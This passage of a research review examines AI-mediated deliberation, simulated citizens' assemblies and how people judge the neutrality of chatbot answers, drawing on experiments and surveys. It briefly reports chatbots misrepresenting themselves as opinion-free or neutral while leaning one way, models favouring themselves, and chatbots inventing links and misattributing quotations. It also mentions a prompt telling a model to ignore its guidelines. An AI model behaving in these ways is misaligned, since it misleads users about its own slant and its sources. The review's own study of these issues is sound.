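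The experiment partly answers this objection, because participants changed their positions on the issue itself as well as approving a statement about it. Still, people can change their minds without understanding why others disagree with them. Flechtner claims only that the result fits both explanations, not that it is wrong, and suggests telling them apart with the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure from political science.

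To calculate the index, researchers ask participants to rate a list of considerations, such as whether private insurers have too much influence, and to rank several policies. For each pair of participants, they work out the correlation between the two people's ratings, *c*, and the correlation between their rankings, *p*. Then

index = 1 − 2 × (average of |c − p| over all pairs)

If *c* and *p* are both 0.2, the two people agree on little, but they disagree about policies roughly as much as about the reasons for them. The difference between *c* and *p* is zero, which is the best possible result, so a group can score highly and still have a minority. If *c* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.2, the two people share most of their concerns but want different policies, which lowers the score. As far as Flechtner's discussion indicates, nobody has yet reported this index for the Habermas Machine.

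When participants are kept apart, people with unpopular views may find it easier to write an opinion privately than to say it in front of four people who disagree. But they can answer questions about it or correct misunderstandings only through the machine. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* acknowledges that participants may also build less trust and empathy when kept apart. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support these human relationships in democratic life.

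### When models replace the participants

Some projects also use language models to simulate the discussion. This would be an inexpensive way to find out what a group might conclude, provided that disagreement among models resembles disagreement among people.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared AI discussions with records of 100 human groups discussing a logic puzzle. The puzzle presents several cards and asks which ones people must turn over to test a rule, such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The correct answer is the vowels and the odd numbers. Shao created one AI participant for each person, gave it the answer that person had chosen before the discussion, and let the AI participants discuss the puzzle.

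In 24% of the human groups, everyone ended with the same answer. But about a fifth of the people never posted a message, and the records kept their last known answer. Of the 45 groups where everyone posted, 51.1% reached full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the matching groups of models in the model's ordinary chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode.

The models' agreement was weak evidence that their answer was right. Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", so that the model couldn't recall the solution to a famous puzzle. In reasoning mode, almost all the groups still agreed, but 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer. In chat mode, much of the agreement on the original puzzle came from the discussion. When the AI participants couldn't see each other's messages, 31% of the groups reached full agreement, and 4.7% agreed on a wrong answer. When they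 could, these figures rose to 87% and 32%.

Most consultations deal with less clear-cut questions than a logic puzzle. Shao also tried the method on five groups, with 20 people in total, who had discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. The models kept to their assigned opinions more than people did. Five groups are too few to establish much, but the result is a reason not to assume that models always agree too readily.

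Flechtner examined questions closer to those of a real consultation. Groups of five models each answered the survey from one of 12 citizens' assemblies twice. In two-thirds of the 1,980 runs, the models held a discussion between the two surveys, and the rest had no discussion, for comparison. The models' discussions scored about as well as people's on an automated measure of respect, justification and engagement with others. But the models' initial answers were only about a third as far apart as those of the human participants. Mixing models from different companies increased the variation a little, but the groups remained much less varied than human ones.

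Discussion raised the models' Deliberative Reason Index by about 0.03 when they received detailed instructions on how to deliberate, compared with about 0.10 for people. The models' index rose most on practical questions, such as what to do about a bridge, and fell on some ethically contested ones, such as a policy on begging. The models' answers also moved slightly further apart during discussion, while people's moved closer together. This doesn't contradict Shao's main result, because Shao gave the models real people's differing answers to start from, while Flechtner's models mostly started with similar ones.

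For an organization that wants to know what objections a policy will meet, this lack of variety may be worse than a careless summary. Someone can find a view that a summary left out by going back to the original replies, but a simulated assembly may never have produced that view.

### Adding missing perspectives

Real meetings leave people out too. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a tool that listens to a discussion and suggests who is missing from it. A language model reads the transcript and invents three people the decision might affect, giving each a name, a background and political leanings. It then writes what each might disagree with, what they think the group has overlooked, and a question they might ask.

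They tried the tool at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how to make their university more sustainable. Most of the students already cared about the environment, and no staff or local residents took part. After half an hour of small-group discussion, the facilitators introduced the tool. It suggested considering people such as a facilities worker and a small business owner who was worried about costs. The students said it raised perspectives they hadn't considered, and two groups adopted questions about small businesses that closely resembled ones the tool had written.

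Most of the tool's questions didn't make the final list, and some students found them too general. The model's instructions to keep its questions "relatively general" probably contributed to this. Students also reported more empathy after the assembly for people who disagreed with them. But they had also spent the day in other discussions, and there was no comparison group, so the tool may not have been responsible.

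The tool could also misrepresent the people it is supposed to include. A model may produce a caricature, such as a business owner who cares only about money, and leave the group with a lower opinion of real business owners. Some students dismissed certain invented people as too self-interested. Fulay and Roy didn't ask any real business owners or university staff whether the tool had described their concerns correctly, so nobody knows how often it did.

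A small experiment by Flechtner shows how exaggeration can arise even when a developer starts from real data. Flechtner sorted the participants in three citizens' assemblies into five clusters by their survey answers and had a model describe each cluster's outlook. Five AI participants then adopted these outlooks and held a discussion. Their initial answers were about 50% further apart than those of people in real assemblies. Some of this gap was inevitable, because every AI group had one member from each cluster. But the instructions also said that each cluster rated its five most distinctive considerations "very high" or "very low", even when it differed only moderately from the average.

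The added variety didn't make the discussions more like human ones. People in the real assemblies moved closer together on considerations, and more so on policies. The AI participants moved closer only on considerations, and their Deliberative Reason Index didn't improve. This was a pilot study of 60 discussions on three topics, but it gives some reason to doubt that a simulated business owner would weigh a compromise as a real one would.

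One student worried that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and suggested that it should raise missing points without inventing people to make them. Flechtner also accepts using AI to raise considerations people may have overlooked, as long as people do the reasoning. Other students liked the invented biographies because they made the concerns feel real. A list of missing points would be less vivid but easier to check. For example, the students could have asked the owner of a shop near the campus whether the point about costs was true.

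## How wording makes an answer sound like nobody's opinion

Unlike a council that can check a summary against the residents' replies, a person who asks a chatbot a question usually has only the answer. Whether they notice an opinion in it therefore depends largely on the wording.

### One answer, three wordings

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a news story about an invented city that plans to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. In the story, the library director is enthusiastic, a councillor who voted against the plan expects it to run late and over budget, and a survey gives residents' views. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether the renovation is a good idea. The chatbot could use the story in three ways.

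| Wording | The chatbot's answer |
|---|---|
| Unattributed | "The $4.7 million renovation is a turning point for public education, though the timeline is ambitious." |
| Attributed | "The library director calls the $4.7 million renovation a turning point for public education. A councillor who voted against it calls the timeline unrealistic." |
| With shares of opinion | The attributed answer, plus: "In a recent survey, 62% of residents supported the renovation, 27% opposed it and 11% were undecided." |

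All three answers give the same facts about the renovation, but the unattributed one presents the director's opinion as fact and reduces the councillor's objection to a mild reservation. Attribution lets the resident consider that the director runs the libraries that would get the money. But naming one supporter and one opponent might suggest that opinion is evenly split. The survey figures correct that impression, though they don't help predict whether the project will go over budget.

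The story also mentions that the city's 2019 parks project cost 40% more than planned, which is a better clue. A chatbot should probably state the overrun without attribution, because "Critics say the parks project went over budget" would make a fact that anyone can check sound like an opinion.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopaedias, bases its definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's rules. A neutral article should have an even tone, present significant views in proportion, separate facts from opinions, and avoid stating seriously contested claims as facts. An unattributed answer has an even tone but doesn't meet the other requirements.

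### What gets lost when AI retells a text

Ghafouri and Ferrara had a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, retell the library story 100 times in a row. They told the model to share the important parts, and each retelling started from the previous one. They repeated the chain 100 times and tracked 26 details. The city's name survived in every chain. Most of the percentages and quotations disappeared, and half of the hedges, such as "likely to increase", were gone after one retelling.

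They did the same with a text that described three perspectives on data privacy, using phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes". By the end, a disagreement between people had turned into a description of how the issue works. On average, fewer than one of the three perspectives survived, and only 59% of the texts still acknowledged trade-offs. The model had added numbered or bulleted lists, which the original didn't have, and used more words like "framework" and "pillars". It had hardly taken sides, judging by another model's advocacy ratings, which rose from 1.04 to 1.88 out of 5.

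The researchers started with ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. In the retellings, the tentative versions became more confident and the certain ones less so, and all ten ended up moderately confident. A reader at the end of the chain could no longer tell a guess from a well-established finding by the tone.

People who read the final texts found them more credible and polished than the originals, but less balanced, and they remembered fewer facts. This is some of the best evidence that a text can gain authority as it loses its sources. But most text goes through far fewer than a hundred retellings, though most of the losses came in the first 20. The retellings also changed many features at once. The library story, for example, shrank from 195 words to about 50, so the final texts may have seemed more credible because they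 were shorter rather than because names were missing.

### Seven features of an impersonal answer

| Feature | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Encyclopaedic tone | Readers may assume that editors have applied an encyclopaedia's rules. |
| No named speaker | Readers may take a judgement for a fact, and can't ask who gains from it. |
| "Studies show" | Readers can't tell whether there are two studies or 200, or whether others disagree. |
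| A single finished text | Readers don't see the other answers that the model could have given. |
| Tidy layout | A list of "three key factors" looks complete even if there is a fourth. |
| Citations | Readers may assume that the sources are neutral and support the answer. |
| "I have no opinions" | Readers may conclude that the answer doesn't favour anyone. |

These are all plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. On tone, Bertina and Shakeri argue that people can't directly observe the quality of advice, so they judge it by fluent language, a confident manner and a professional-looking interface. Bertina and Shakeri don't test this, but they describe an experiment in which people rated ChatGPT's advice on 50 personal dilemmas as more balanced than newspaper columnists' advice. ChatGPT's impersonal voice may have helped, since columnists write under their own names and often have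 strong personalities. But ChatGPT also gave different advice, which may have been more balanced.

Sounding objective can make people trust a chatbot less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with chatbots that had different personas. They gave the "objective" one an average trust rating of 3.73, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary one, and respected it less. However, people became less confident in their opinions in 13.9% of the discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. So they may have disliked having their views challenged, rather than the chatbot's tone. This would fit *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), where participants trusted a balanced chatbot more than one that opposed them.

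Most evidence about layout comes from asking people how they judge a text. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), 96% of participants said they judged posts by their content, 79% by writing style, 61% by formatting and 50% by links. But people don't always know what influenced them, and they may read a LinkedIn post more suspiciously than a chatbot's answer.

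Two experiments varied the sources shown with an AI's answers, but neither measured whether a source makes an answer seem neutral. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026) tested an AI assistant with older adults. The type of information the assistant cited affected how intelligent it seemed. A more agreeable manner had no detectable effect on this, though it made the assistant seem more empathetic and likeable. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people initially trusted answers with a source label slightly more than answers with a percentage showing the chatbot's confidence.

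The length of an answer can affect how one-sided it is. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a repeat of a *Washington Post* test of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. One-sided answers became much rarer without the original test's 30-word limit and style instructions. A user who asks for a one-sentence answer may therefore get a more partisan one. Testing whether readers mistake a single text for the only possible answer would need a separate experiment.

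### How Americans judge the slant of AI answers

Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford University and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College ran the largest study of whether readers notice a political slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). More than 10,000 Americans then judged the answers. Participants compared answers head to head and made 180,126 evaluations in all (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

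On 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Democrats and Republicans agreed on the direction, but Republicans saw a stronger slant. Participants saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's, which they couldn't reliably distinguish from neutral. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that people thought OpenAI's o3 leaned towards Democrats on 27 topics and had no slant on the other three. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reports that they saw no slant on 21 topics, a Democratic one on six and a Republican one on three.

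The models are now old, and rankings like this don't last. Elon Musk's xAI came second for left-leaning slant in the original study, and its Grok came first when the researchers repeated it with models available in late summer 2025. But in the 2026 Swedish study, Grok was the most conservative of the six models on several issues.

One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness". It didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and people rated the answer as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

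People generally saw less slant in answers written under the neutrality instruction and thought those answers were better. Polarization Research Lab reports that perceived slant fell most among Republicans. The neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". People also trusted these answers more and were more willing to use the models that wrote them.

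The neutral answers also had more arguments in them, and the study didn't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the wording, so we can't conclude that the words themselves produced the trust. The sentence "After careful consideration of a complex issue, the death penalty should be abolished" uses two of the favoured words and gives no argument for the other side. If readers trusted it more than a plain "the death penalty should be abolished", this would be strong evidence that wording alone can mislead them.

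An instruction to be neutral may also change a model's wording without removing its underlying preference. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that telling two models to be "neutral and unbiased" barely reduced their tendency to favour themselves. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a preference-trained model answered all 84 open-ended prompts neutrally and with several perspectives, but its internal processing still had partisan patterns.

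According to Harrison, Hall accepts that an answer can seem neutral to users and be factually wrong, or be correct and not seem neutral. Hall's essay, *AI's Political Architecture*, gives an example from 2024, when someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. The study mostly avoided this problem by using questions of value, and the researchers plan to test questions with clear factual answers next. Hall suspects people may perceive even a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" as biased.

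Another limit, which matters more for the illusion of objectivity, is that the study measures only the slant that people notice. If an answer leaves out a minority view that few participants have heard of, most of them will rate it as neutral. Companies that train their models on such ratings could remove the obvious slant and leave these omissions in place. They have a commercial reason to remove the slant people notice, since *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a perceived slant higher in quality.

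### Rewording the news

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of wording. They took ten opinion headlines, each with a short description, from the liberal news channel MSNBC and had OpenAI's o3-mini reword them in two ways. One original headline was "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate".

In the first experiment, the model could only swap emotional words for milder ones, so "attack" became "criticism" and "license" became "permission". Each of the 176 conservative participants saw a random mix of original and reworded headlines. In the second experiment, which had 176 conservative and 172 liberal participants, the model could also restructure sentences to suit "a conservative communication style". It described Trump's action as "viewed as permitting discrimination" and referred to simplifying hiring regulations.

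The researchers also had models simulate the participants, giving each simulated reader the age, gender, race and attitudes of a real one. The table shows how much the rewording changed conservatives' average ratings on seven-point scales. The simulated figures come from o3-mini.

| Rating | Milder words: people | Milder words: simulated | Reframing: people | Reframing: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
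| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthy | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Open to considering the view | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

Milder words had no statistically significant effects on real people. But a different group of conservatives, who saw both versions side by side, rated the milder ones as slightly less biased (59.4 against 63.1 out of 100). People can apparently notice milder language when they can compare versions, but a chatbot user usually sees only one.

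Reframing improved all four ratings among conservatives, each by less than half a point. Liberals also trusted the reframed headlines slightly more, by 0.14 points, and their other ratings didn't change significantly. The researchers found no sign that liberals saw the new headlines as watered down, which had been a worry.

The simulated readers got the first experiment entirely wrong, and all six models the researchers tried made the same mistake. In the second, o3-mini overstated the effects on conservatives' ratings of bias and completeness by about two and a half times, but came fairly close on trust. Three of the other models predicted a backlash among liberals that didn't happen. The models also predicted that reframing would work best on people with a strong political identity, but it worked best on people with little trust in the media. A company that tested its chatbot's wording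 only on simulated readers could easily conclude that milder words had solved the problem.

Feroz and Kunst present the reframing as a way to help people listen to the other side, and it may well do that. It also illustrates how rewording can obscure who holds an opinion. The original headline is plainly a columnist's opinion. The reworded phrase, "viewed as permitting discrimination", sounds like a report of what people think, without identifying those people. Conservatives trusted the headlines more when it was harder to tell whose opinion they were reading.

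The experiment can't establish that this was the reason, because the reframing also changed the emphasis and style. In 38% of judgements, conservatives who compared the versions thought the factual claims had changed too. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing "viewed as permitting discrimination" with "civil rights lawyers say it permits discrimination". If readers trusted the first version more, vagueness about the source would be a likely explanation.

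### What chatbots say about their own neutrality

Chatbots sometimes state explicitly that they have no opinions. In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard 14 questions about ontology, meaning assumptions about what exists. An example is whether a human is a separate individual or part of a larger community of living things.

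None of the four said it had beliefs. Copilot generally presented its answers as objective, the result of statistical patterns and free of personal opinions. GPT-4 replied that its developers had set its objectives, but that these "do not constitute beliefs or values in the human sense". Bard claimed to strive for neutrality and objectivity, but added that its training data and algorithms inevitably gave it a stance. GPT-3.5 and Bard said that their answers reflected a particular worldview.

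The chatbots made these disclosures only when the researchers asked. When they defined a human being in the ordinary way, all four started from a biological individual and offered alternatives only after further prompting. GPT-4 also suggested that stating the assumptions behind every answer might make answers too complicated for the public. That concern is reasonable, but if the assumptions are left out by default, most users will never see them. Haghighi and colleagues describe the exercise as exploratory and asked each question only once. The chatbots they tested are also several generations old.

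Newer models make similar statements. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, an informal test by a software company, GPT-5.4 described its answers as "designed to be politically neutral". It then chose "left-leaning" over "right-leaning", as did the other five models. The poll had no neutral option, so it is weak evidence of a lean, but it shows that a model can describe itself as both neutral and left-leaning in one reply.

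Models say such things partly because developers train them to. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted phrases in the training data for OLMo 2, an openly documented model. "I don't have personal opinions" appeared about 0.04 times per billion tokens in text similar to what the model first learned from, and about 224 times per billion in the example conversations that later taught it to behave as an assistant. Such text is rare on the web, so the model learned the phrase mainly from examples that somebody had chosen.

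Šekrst argues that a statement is evidence about a speaker's inner state only if that state helped to produce it. A recording of someone saying "it's raining" isn't evidence about today's weather. The paper is mainly about claims of consciousness. A small version of OLMo 2 denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. The same reasoning seems to apply to opinions. If training teaches a model to deny having opinions, it will do so whether or not its answers lean to one side. Much larger commercial models might behave differently, and their developers rarely publish the data needed to check.

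A chatbot's claim to have no personal opinions could be true, because a program can reproduce other people's leanings without holding a view. But a reader may wrongly infer that its answers have no leaning either. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes that ChatGPT denies having political views when asked directly, though its answers to questionnaires tend to lean left. None of these studies tested whether readers take such denials to mean that the answers are neutral.

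### Which features researchers have tested

The evidence is strongest for attribution and balanced wording. Experiments have found that changing them affects how biased or trustworthy a text seems, but both the Stanford study and the news experiments also changed the content. The evidence on tone is mixed, source labels have a small effect on trust, and the evidence on layout comes mostly from people's accounts of their own judgements. The effects of "studies show", a single finished text and "I have no opinions" are still supported only by argument.

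Most of these experiments also ask whether people trust a text or think it is biased, not whether they know that others disagree. Researchers could test whether people know this by showing each participant one of the three answers in the library example and asking what share of residents opposed the renovation. If people who read the unattributed answer guessed 5% and those who read the attributed one guessed 30%, naming the speakers would have made readers more aware of the minority.

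## Whether people take chatbots to be neutral

People's existing opinions about chatbots may affect how they take an answer, whatever its wording. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed people about these opinions, but have often asked about trust or accuracy rather than neutrality.

### Trust, accuracy and neutrality

People trust a chatbot if they are willing to rely on it, even if only because it is quick and a mistake wouldn't matter much. They may think its statements are accurate but suspect it of choosing the ones that help one party. Others may think it has no reason to favour anyone but expect it to get dates wrong.

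Some polls ask about accuracy and neutrality in a single question. In June 2026, the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights asked Americans how much they trusted AI to provide accurate and unbiased information. According to 660 AM The Answer's *Poll*, 57% of voters answered "not very much" or "not at all". A voter who thought AI was accurate but left-leaning had no way to say so, and the 57% could be mostly people worried about errors or mostly people worried about slant.

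### Who trusts news from chatbots

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at the University of Oxford, surveys people in dozens of countries about how they get their news. In its Digital News Report 2026, 20% of people trusted news from chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. Among chatbot users, 44% trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users, according to the report's chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*.

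These percentages fit together only if about 11 in every 100 people were users, which is close to the 10% who got news from chatbots every week. About 5 of those 11 users trusted news from chatbots, as did about 15 of the 89 non-users. So most people who trusted chatbots for news, and most who didn't, were judging something they didn't regularly use.

People who already trust chatbots are more likely to start using them, so the gap in trust between users and non-users doesn't prove that using a chatbot makes people trust it. Trust and use are also correlated across countries. In the UK, only 6% trusted answers from chatbots and 4% used them to get news, according to Press Gazette's *news publishing trends for 2026*.

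The 44% figure also doesn't measure how many users think chatbots are neutral. When people explained why they used chatbots for news, 42% said they wanted more depth or explanation and 39% said chatbots were faster. The reported reason closest to neutrality was wanting to combine stories from different outlets, which 35% gave.

How people use chatbots may be more revealing. A third of people who used them for news had asked one how reliable a news source was. This use ranked highly in Hungary and Romania, where trust in the news is low, and in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free. These users were treating the chatbot as what Messeri and Crockett call an Arbiter. They presumably thought its opinion of the source was worth having, though they may not have thought it perfectly neutral.

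People are using AI more without becoming more comfortable with AI journalism. In the Reuters Institute's nine-country *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025, but only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI (Abu-Fadel, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, 2026). The share who were comfortable was also 12% the year before, when the survey covered six countries (Columbia Journalism Review, *AI Versus Accuracy?*, 2026). But people could be uncomfortable with AI-made news because they expect mistakes or worry about journalists' jobs, so this share doesn't measure perceived bias.

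### Whether people think chatbots are accurate

The Pew Research Center has asked more directly about accuracy. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025, and that 65% never did. Of those who ever did, 57% said they at least sometimes came across information they thought was inaccurate. The newsletter Plainspoke (2026) adds that 29% of these users found it easy to tell what was true, 36% found it difficult and 34% weren't sure. In 2025, 24% had found it easy, according to the Pew Research Center.

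Many more people see AI answers they didn't ask for. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of adults in the same survey came across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. According to Plainspoke, 58% of those who had seen the summaries trusted them at least somewhat, up from 53% a year earlier.

People who notice a chatbot's errors could still think it is neutral. A reader may blame a glitch if a chatbot gets the cost of a library renovation wrong, but may suspect a motive if a newspaper known for opposing public spending makes the same mistake.

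Pew Research Center also asked people who don't use chatbots about five possible reasons: lack of interest, privacy, inaccuracy, not knowing how, and fear of being judged (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Doubt about accuracy was a major reason for 45% and a minor one for another 30%. Bias wasn't on the list, so the results can't show how many people avoid chatbots because they think chatbots are partisan.

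### Which source treats all sides fairly

*The Evolving News Landscape* (Media Insight Project, 2026) measured fairness and accuracy separately. In February 2026, researchers asked 1,092 American adults and 1,009 teenagers aged 13 to 17 whether national news outlets, local news outlets, independent creators or influencers, or AI chatbots were the best source for each of four purposes. The table gives the share who chose chatbots.

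| Purpose | Adults | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all sides fairly | 10% | 21% |
| Verify and get the facts right | 9% | 17% |
| Give people useful information | 10% | 15% |
| Help people understand the world around them | 7% | 12% |

Adults rarely chose chatbots for anything, and they hardly distinguished between fairness and accuracy. When asked about treating all sides fairly, 30% of adults chose local news, 28% national news and 25% independent creators. Teenagers were twice as likely as adults to consider chatbots the fairest source, and chose them for fairness nearly as often as they chose national news (25%) or creators (23%). Teenagers chose chatbots more often for fairness than for any other purpose, but the lead over accuracy was only four points, which is within the 4.3-point margin of error for teenagers and may not mean much.

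The question required participants to pick the fairest of four sources. A teenager who thought all four were unfair might have picked chatbots as the least bad, and an adult who thought chatbots were quite fair might still have picked the local paper. So the 21% doesn't measure how many teenagers think chatbots are neutral.

The survey gives a rough upper limit on how many people who get news from chatbots consider them the fairest source. About 30% of adults ever got news from chatbots. Even if everyone who called chatbots the fairest source belonged to that group, they would make up only a third of it. The same calculation for teenagers gives 36%. Most people who get news from chatbots therefore don't consider them the fairest source, though they could still think a chatbot is fairer than the national news but not the local paper.

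The researchers asked about confidence separately, and 4% of adults and 11% of teenagers had a great deal of confidence in news from chatbots. Chatbots ranked last of the four sources. But among people who used each source, confidence in chatbots was similar to confidence in influencers and only slightly lower than confidence in news outlets, according to the American Press Institute. Some of the doubt also seems to come from people who have never used chatbots for news. In one question, 69% of adults said they never got news from chatbots, but only 50% said so in the confidence question, and almost everyone else gave a rating. Roughly a fifth of adults therefore seem to have rated a source they had said they never used.

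### Interviews with regular users

Interviewers can ask people what they mean by "biased", which a survey with fixed answers can't do. For *Action, Ease & Personalization*, the Center for News, Technology and Innovation, a research organization, interviewed 53 people in the United States and India in October 2025. They all used chatbots at least once a week and followed current events at least somewhat closely. The interviewers asked them to share their screens, show how they used chatbots and talk through what they were thinking.

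In both countries, some interviewees worried that chatbots were biased, while others thought them less biased than other sources. Many of the Indian interviewees saw chatbots as neutral aggregators that collect information from many places and add little bias of their own. CNTI found that interviewees didn't know much about how chatbots work, whether or not they worried about bias.

Seeing a chatbot as a neutral aggregator resembles the mistake, described by Messeri and Crockett, of thinking that an AI represents every standpoint. People can make this mistake just by believing that the chatbot has gathered all the important views and combined them fairly. But it may have gathered a lopsided set of views, as NewsGuard's audit of election answers suggests.

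The interviewees also judged chatbots more leniently than they judged journalists. Most had a poor opinion of the news media, apart from the outlets they used themselves, and complained of bias, commercial interests and sensationalism. Yet they forgave chatbots for wrong answers and kept trying. They didn't understand journalism any better than they understood chatbots, and their explanations of what made a news outlet credible were mostly vague ideas about its political slant. Perhaps they knew that newspapers had a political slant but had never heard anyone say that their chatbot had one.

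Researchers at Northwestern University heard similar opinions from a smaller group of 20 people, all of whom preferred getting information from AI to going directly to a news publisher. Participants described AI as more convenient, more comprehensive and less biased. CJR reported that Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, told a panel that participants knew the answers weren't perfect but thought the convenience was worth it. They considered AI less biased even though they expected errors, so they were judging neutrality separately from accuracy.

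### Citations as reassurance

Citations encouraged this trust in both studies. Participants in the Northwestern study looked for names such as CNN or the *New York Times*, often without opening the links. Some called this a "transitive property", meaning that if they trusted CNN, they could trust an AI that cited it. CNTI found that interviewees usually assumed an answer matched its sources and rarely felt a need to check. They were more likely to check when the answer contradicted what they already thought, or when a mistake could have serious consequences, as with a question about their legal rights.

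This reasoning has two weaknesses. First, the chatbot may misreport the source. CJR notes that tests by its research partner, the Tow Center, found misattributed quotations and invented links. Second, even an answer that matches its sources depends on which sources the chatbot used and which parts it repeated. It could accurately cite an article for the cost of the library renovation and omit the paragraph about the parks project that went over budget. Readers who check only when an answer surprises them are also unlikely to discover that it omits a view they have never heard of.

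People report more clicking in surveys than the interviews would suggest. According to the Reuters Institute, 9% of people across 27 countries used chatbots for news, and 4% of people said they always or often clicked through to the original source, which would be nearly half of those chatbot users. Chatbot users were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify the news or learn about the source. But the Reuters Institute warns that people may overstate how carefully they check things.

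### What interviews with selected users can't show

Both studies chose people who already used chatbots, which could make the belief that chatbots are neutral seem more common than it is. Suppose 20 out of 100 people think chatbots are less biased than newspapers, and 15 of those 20 use a chatbot every week, as do 15 of the other 80. Half of the weekly users would then hold the belief, compared with a fifth of the public.

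Interviews with current users also miss anyone who tried a chatbot, decided it was partisan and gave up. They can't show whether people used chatbots because they already thought them neutral or came to think so later. CNTI therefore avoids percentages. It recruited a varied group to find a range of opinions, so its comparison of India and the United States can guide a larger survey but doesn't measure national differences.

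### The machine heuristic

One explanation for why people expect machines to be neutral is the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are more objective than people. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed it in 2008 as one of several shortcuts that people use to judge information online, where they can't investigate everything they read. For example, if an algorithm chose a news story for the front page, readers may assume that no editor's politics influenced the choice.

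The shortcut rests on the belief that machines follow fixed rules and have no emotions or personal interests. In 2019, Sundar and Kim tested the shortcut outside the news, with people booking a flight through an online agent. Those who believed more strongly that machines are objective and secure were more willing to give their credit card details to an automated agent than to a human one.

Assuming that a machine is neutral because it has no stake in the answer works well for a calculator, which gives everyone the same answer. A chatbot has no career or social circle to protect either, but that doesn't make its answers neutral. A company can write a recruitment form that favours graduates of certain universities, even though the form itself has no stake in who is hired.

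People can also distrust machines. Molina and Sundar describe a "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are too rigid for tasks that require interpretation or judgement. Psychologists have found a related reluctance, called algorithm aversion, to trust an algorithm because it seems to ignore context. Someone might therefore trust a machine to add up the cost of the libraries, but not to decide whether they are worth it.

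The theory is hard to test because it includes two opposite shortcuts. If people rate a chatbot as more objective than a journalist, a researcher can attribute the result to the positive shortcut, and if they rate it as less objective, to the negative one. To avoid explaining every result after the fact, researchers need to measure participants' beliefs about machines beforehand or predict which tasks will trigger which shortcut.

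### Bing Chat and Google

Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), in *When the source is a bot*, looked for the machine heuristic by watching people work. In the summer of 2023, 30 adults aged 18 to 39 used both Google and Microsoft's Bing Chat (now Copilot) to advise an imaginary friend on whether to buy an expensive juice detox kit. Participants then chose a second topic, such as Ritalin for children or radiation from wireless routers. The researchers varied which tool people used first, and interviewed them for an hour afterwards.

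A dozen participants showed the machine heuristic with Bing Chat, and none did with Google. One said, "This technology knows everything. What do I know compared to it?" Another said it had never occurred to them to open the sources. The researchers think the difference comes from the design. Google gave people a list of websites to choose from, so they had to think about who was behind each one, while Bing Chat gave them a finished answer first and the sources afterwards.

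The study is less informative about neutrality. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues define the heuristic as a belief that machines are more objective and more trustworthy than people, but the remarks they quote are about how much the chatbot knows, or simply about trusting it. None mentions bias. Their coding scheme also doesn't list any way the heuristic could appear with Google, so a participant who trusted Google's ranking might not have been counted as using it. Most participants had little experience with chatbots, and the researchers don't claim that 12 out of 30 is a typical rate.

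The researchers did find two habits that could help explain why citations are so reassuring. Half of the participants opened Bing Chat's sources, but to check whether it had summarized them correctly rather than whether independent sources agreed. Twelve judged the chatbot by whether they recognized and respected the sites it cited. No participant asked it why it had chosen those sources, although the researchers had shown them beforehand that they could.

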